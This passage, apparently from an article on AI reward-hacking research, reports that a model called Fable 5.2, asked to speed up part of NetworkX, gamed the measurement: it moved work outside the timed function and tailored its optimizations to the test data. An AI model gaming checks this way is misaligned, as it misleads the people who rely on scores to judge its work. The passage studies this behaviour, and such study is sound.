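The researcher also asked Fable 5.2 to speed up part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Nobody had designed this task as a trap, but its scoring had known flaws, and the researcher raised the target so that the model could not reach it easily. Fable 5.2 had hardly cheated on most of the researcher's purpose-built tests, but on this task it moved an unusual amount of work outside the measured function and tailored its optimizations to the test data. This is a single task in a study that the researcher calls very tentative. But moving work outside the measured function resembles CUDA-L1's hidden streams, and it would gain the model nothing if the score did not depend on speed.
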